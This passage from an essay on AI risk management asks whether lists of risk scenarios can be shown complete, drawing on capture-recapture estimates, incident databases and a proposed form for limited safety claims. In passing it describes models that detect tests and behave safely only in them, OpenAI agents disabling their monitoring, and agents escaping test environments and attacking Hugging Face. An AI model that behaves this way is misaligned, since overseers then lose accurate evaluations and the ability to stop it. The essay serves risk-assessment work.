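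These figures show that most lists are incomplete, but they don't show how complete the lists are when combined. The 24 subdomains come from the frameworks, so they can't include a danger that every author missed. Capture-recapture could estimate how many risks are missing, but it needs the number of risks that two independent lists share, and nobody seems to have published that. *AIR 2024* (2024) compares the categories in eight government and 16 company policies, but the companies' lists aren't independent if the companies read each other's policies.

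An invented example shows how much this matters. Two frameworks each cover 8 of 24 subdomains. If their authors chose independently, the lists would share 8 × 8 ÷ 24, or about 2.7 subdomains on average, and an overlap of that size leads back to the correct total of 24. Now suppose that the second group of authors had read the first framework and borrowed from it, so that the lists share five:

(8 × 8) ÷ 5 = 12.8

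The estimate is now about half the true number. Borrowing makes the lists look more complete while adding nothing to them.

How analysts match entries can push the estimate too high or too low. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that the repository keeps equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries. Suppose two lists have 40 entries each. An analyst who accepts only near-identical wording might find 4 matches and estimate 400 risks in total, while one who matches loosely might find 32 and estimate 50. Even with perfect matching, the estimate can be wrong because some risks are much easier to think of than others. In such cases, *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) recommends estimating only the number of items that have a reasonable chance of appearing on at least one list.

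Incident databases record events instead of ideas, which should make them better data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the size of two of them, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) that of a third:

| Database | Entries in 2026 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated |
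| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Events that led to certain harms, and events that plausibly could |
| AIAAIC repository | More than 2,200 | Incidents and controversies |

The databases use different definitions, which alone makes them hard to compare. They also aren't independent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both take incidents from news articles. An overlap between them would therefore mainly help to estimate how many incidents reach the news. A count based on news reports in June 2026 would have missed Anthropic's first breach, which the company had not yet disclosed.

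The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the source of events stays the same. The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), so it had more than doubled in two years. That growth could reflect more use of AI, new uses, or more attention from reporters, and each would affect the estimate differently. The databases are still useful for finding scenarios a developer has overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how many remain.

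### Why AI is harder than floods, and where it is easier

A scenario set for AI goes out of date whenever the system changes, whereas a thousand-year flood level can stay roughly right for decades. Li and colleagues' bound applies to the system that the developer tested, and a new model, tool or group of users can immediately make it invalid. New kinds of use can also appear after a list is finished. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 categories of risk from AI agents at work with ten established classifications, and finds that those classifications were not designed for the risks that agents bring into an organisation. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating risk models frequently, but the workshop participants doubted that such a small, underfunded field could keep up.

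Human attackers are as much of a problem here as they were for counts of past hijackings. A random sample of ordinary work provides little evidence about an attacker who searches for the one request in ten million that gets past a safeguard.

The model may also behave differently in a test. Suppose it does something dangerous in 1 percent of real sessions, but detects nine tests out of ten and behaves safely in those. Testers would see the dangerous behaviour in only 0.1 percent of test sessions. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the tasks in a test and those in real use, but not for a model that treats the same task differently because it detects signs of a test. Some researchers use language models instead of human experts to estimate risks, and the same problem could affect those estimates.

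Very few severe AI events have happened. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for a model of an AI catastrophe, and that near misses are poorly documented. The attack on Hugging Face is now a well-documented exception. A single case like this can reveal a scenario missing from the set, but it can't show how often such events happen.

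A major advantage of testing AI is that developers can run an agent 3,000 times, change one condition and run it again. No one can flood a nuclear plant that often to see what breaks. Repetition works best for frequent, minor failures in ordinary use and worst for rare attacks and models that can detect a test. A missing scenario could do the most harm in those last two cases.

### Three responses to an incomplete list

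Many researchers want to extend the list of scenarios. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers identify risks through published research and open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave, then write a step-by-step scenario for each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, also estimates the probability and harm of selected scenarios. The best argument for this work is that a detailed scenario shows where an attack could be stopped, even if the estimates are poor. But the list is never long enough, and older scenarios become outdated while analysts write new ones.

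Others work backwards from a few outcomes that must not happen. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet and colleagues, argues for firm guarantees that unacceptable events will not happen and for the use of probabilities for everything else. This approach is attractive because a short list of outcomes can cover many causes, as with the American rule on loss of power at nuclear plants.

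Nobody yet knows how to guarantee much about the behaviour of a large language model. Choosing the outcomes also takes imagination, and a high threshold leaves out near misses. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was probably well below that threshold.

Another option is to give up on completeness and prepare responses that work whatever the cause, such as cutting an agent's network access or restoring systems from clean copies. Few AI researchers seem to defend relying on this alone, but several accept part of it. For risks that nobody has foreseen, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adaptive strategies and adding an ample buffer to the estimated risk. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to keep checking whether their controls work, including by measuring the time from an alert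 to an intervention.

This is the only one of the three approaches that can protect against a scenario nobody has written, but it still depends on someone noticing the problem in time. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive, an agent that takes one action per second will already have taken 1,800, and some of OpenAI's agents have been able to disable their monitoring. Developers therefore need scenarios for general responses too, at least to decide how fast and how independent the responses must be. Because scenario lists for AI go out of date so quickly, developers should probably spend more on general responses than a nuclear operator would, and use scenarios mainly to look for ways to defeat those responses.

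### What a defensible claim would state

A developer can't honestly claim to have thought of everything, but it can make a limited claim that others are able to check. The claim should state:

1. **Scope:** which version of the system, with which tools, safeguards and users, and which kinds of harm.
2. **Method of search:** how people looked for scenarios, and what they considered but left out.
3. **Independent searchers:** who else drew up a list without seeing the first one, and how far the two agreed.
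4. **Residual:** an estimate or upper bound for what the list leaves out, with its assumptions, or a plain statement that nobody can give one.
5. **Expiry:** which events, changes or levels of capability will require a new search.

For a hypothetical coding agent, the fourth item might read, "We are 95 percent confident that a new kind of failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 500 sessions of ordinary use by paying customers. We have no estimate for deliberate attacks." The second sentence makes the claim look weaker but is probably more useful to a customer, because it shows what the evidence doesn't cover.

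OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which was in force when its agents attacked Hugging Face, makes no claim to be complete. Compared with the list above, it does best on scope:

| Item | Stated? | What the framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes | Three categories of danger and a threshold for severe harm |
| Method of search | Partly | A general risk assessment, and five criteria for tracking a danger |
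| Independent searchers | No | Outside evaluation of a model if OpenAI thinks it is warranted, but no second list of dangers |
| Residual | No | No estimate and no residual category |
| Expiry | Partly | Periodic review, or review when OpenAI learns something significant |

A 2025 paper by outsiders checks the framework's scope by mapping the risks that OpenAI prioritised for evaluation against the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. This is a good way to find omissions, but it can't reveal a danger that is also missing from the repository.

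The part on expiry needs the most work. The framework's High and Critical levels determine when a model needs more safeguards, but reaching one could also trigger a new search for scenarios. A new tool, a large increase in the number of agents working together, or any escape from a test environment could trigger one too. If escapes had been a trigger, the signs that OpenAI's staff saw from May 2026 would have required a new search two months before the attack.

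Any of OpenAI's four outside evaluators could draw up a second list of scenarios. If OpenAI also recorded each new kind of failure in the training runs it now monitors, it could begin to estimate the residual, meaning the kinds of failure not yet seen in those runs. The estimate would cover only similar training runs and behaviour that the monitors can detect, but outsiders could compare it with the next year's incidents.
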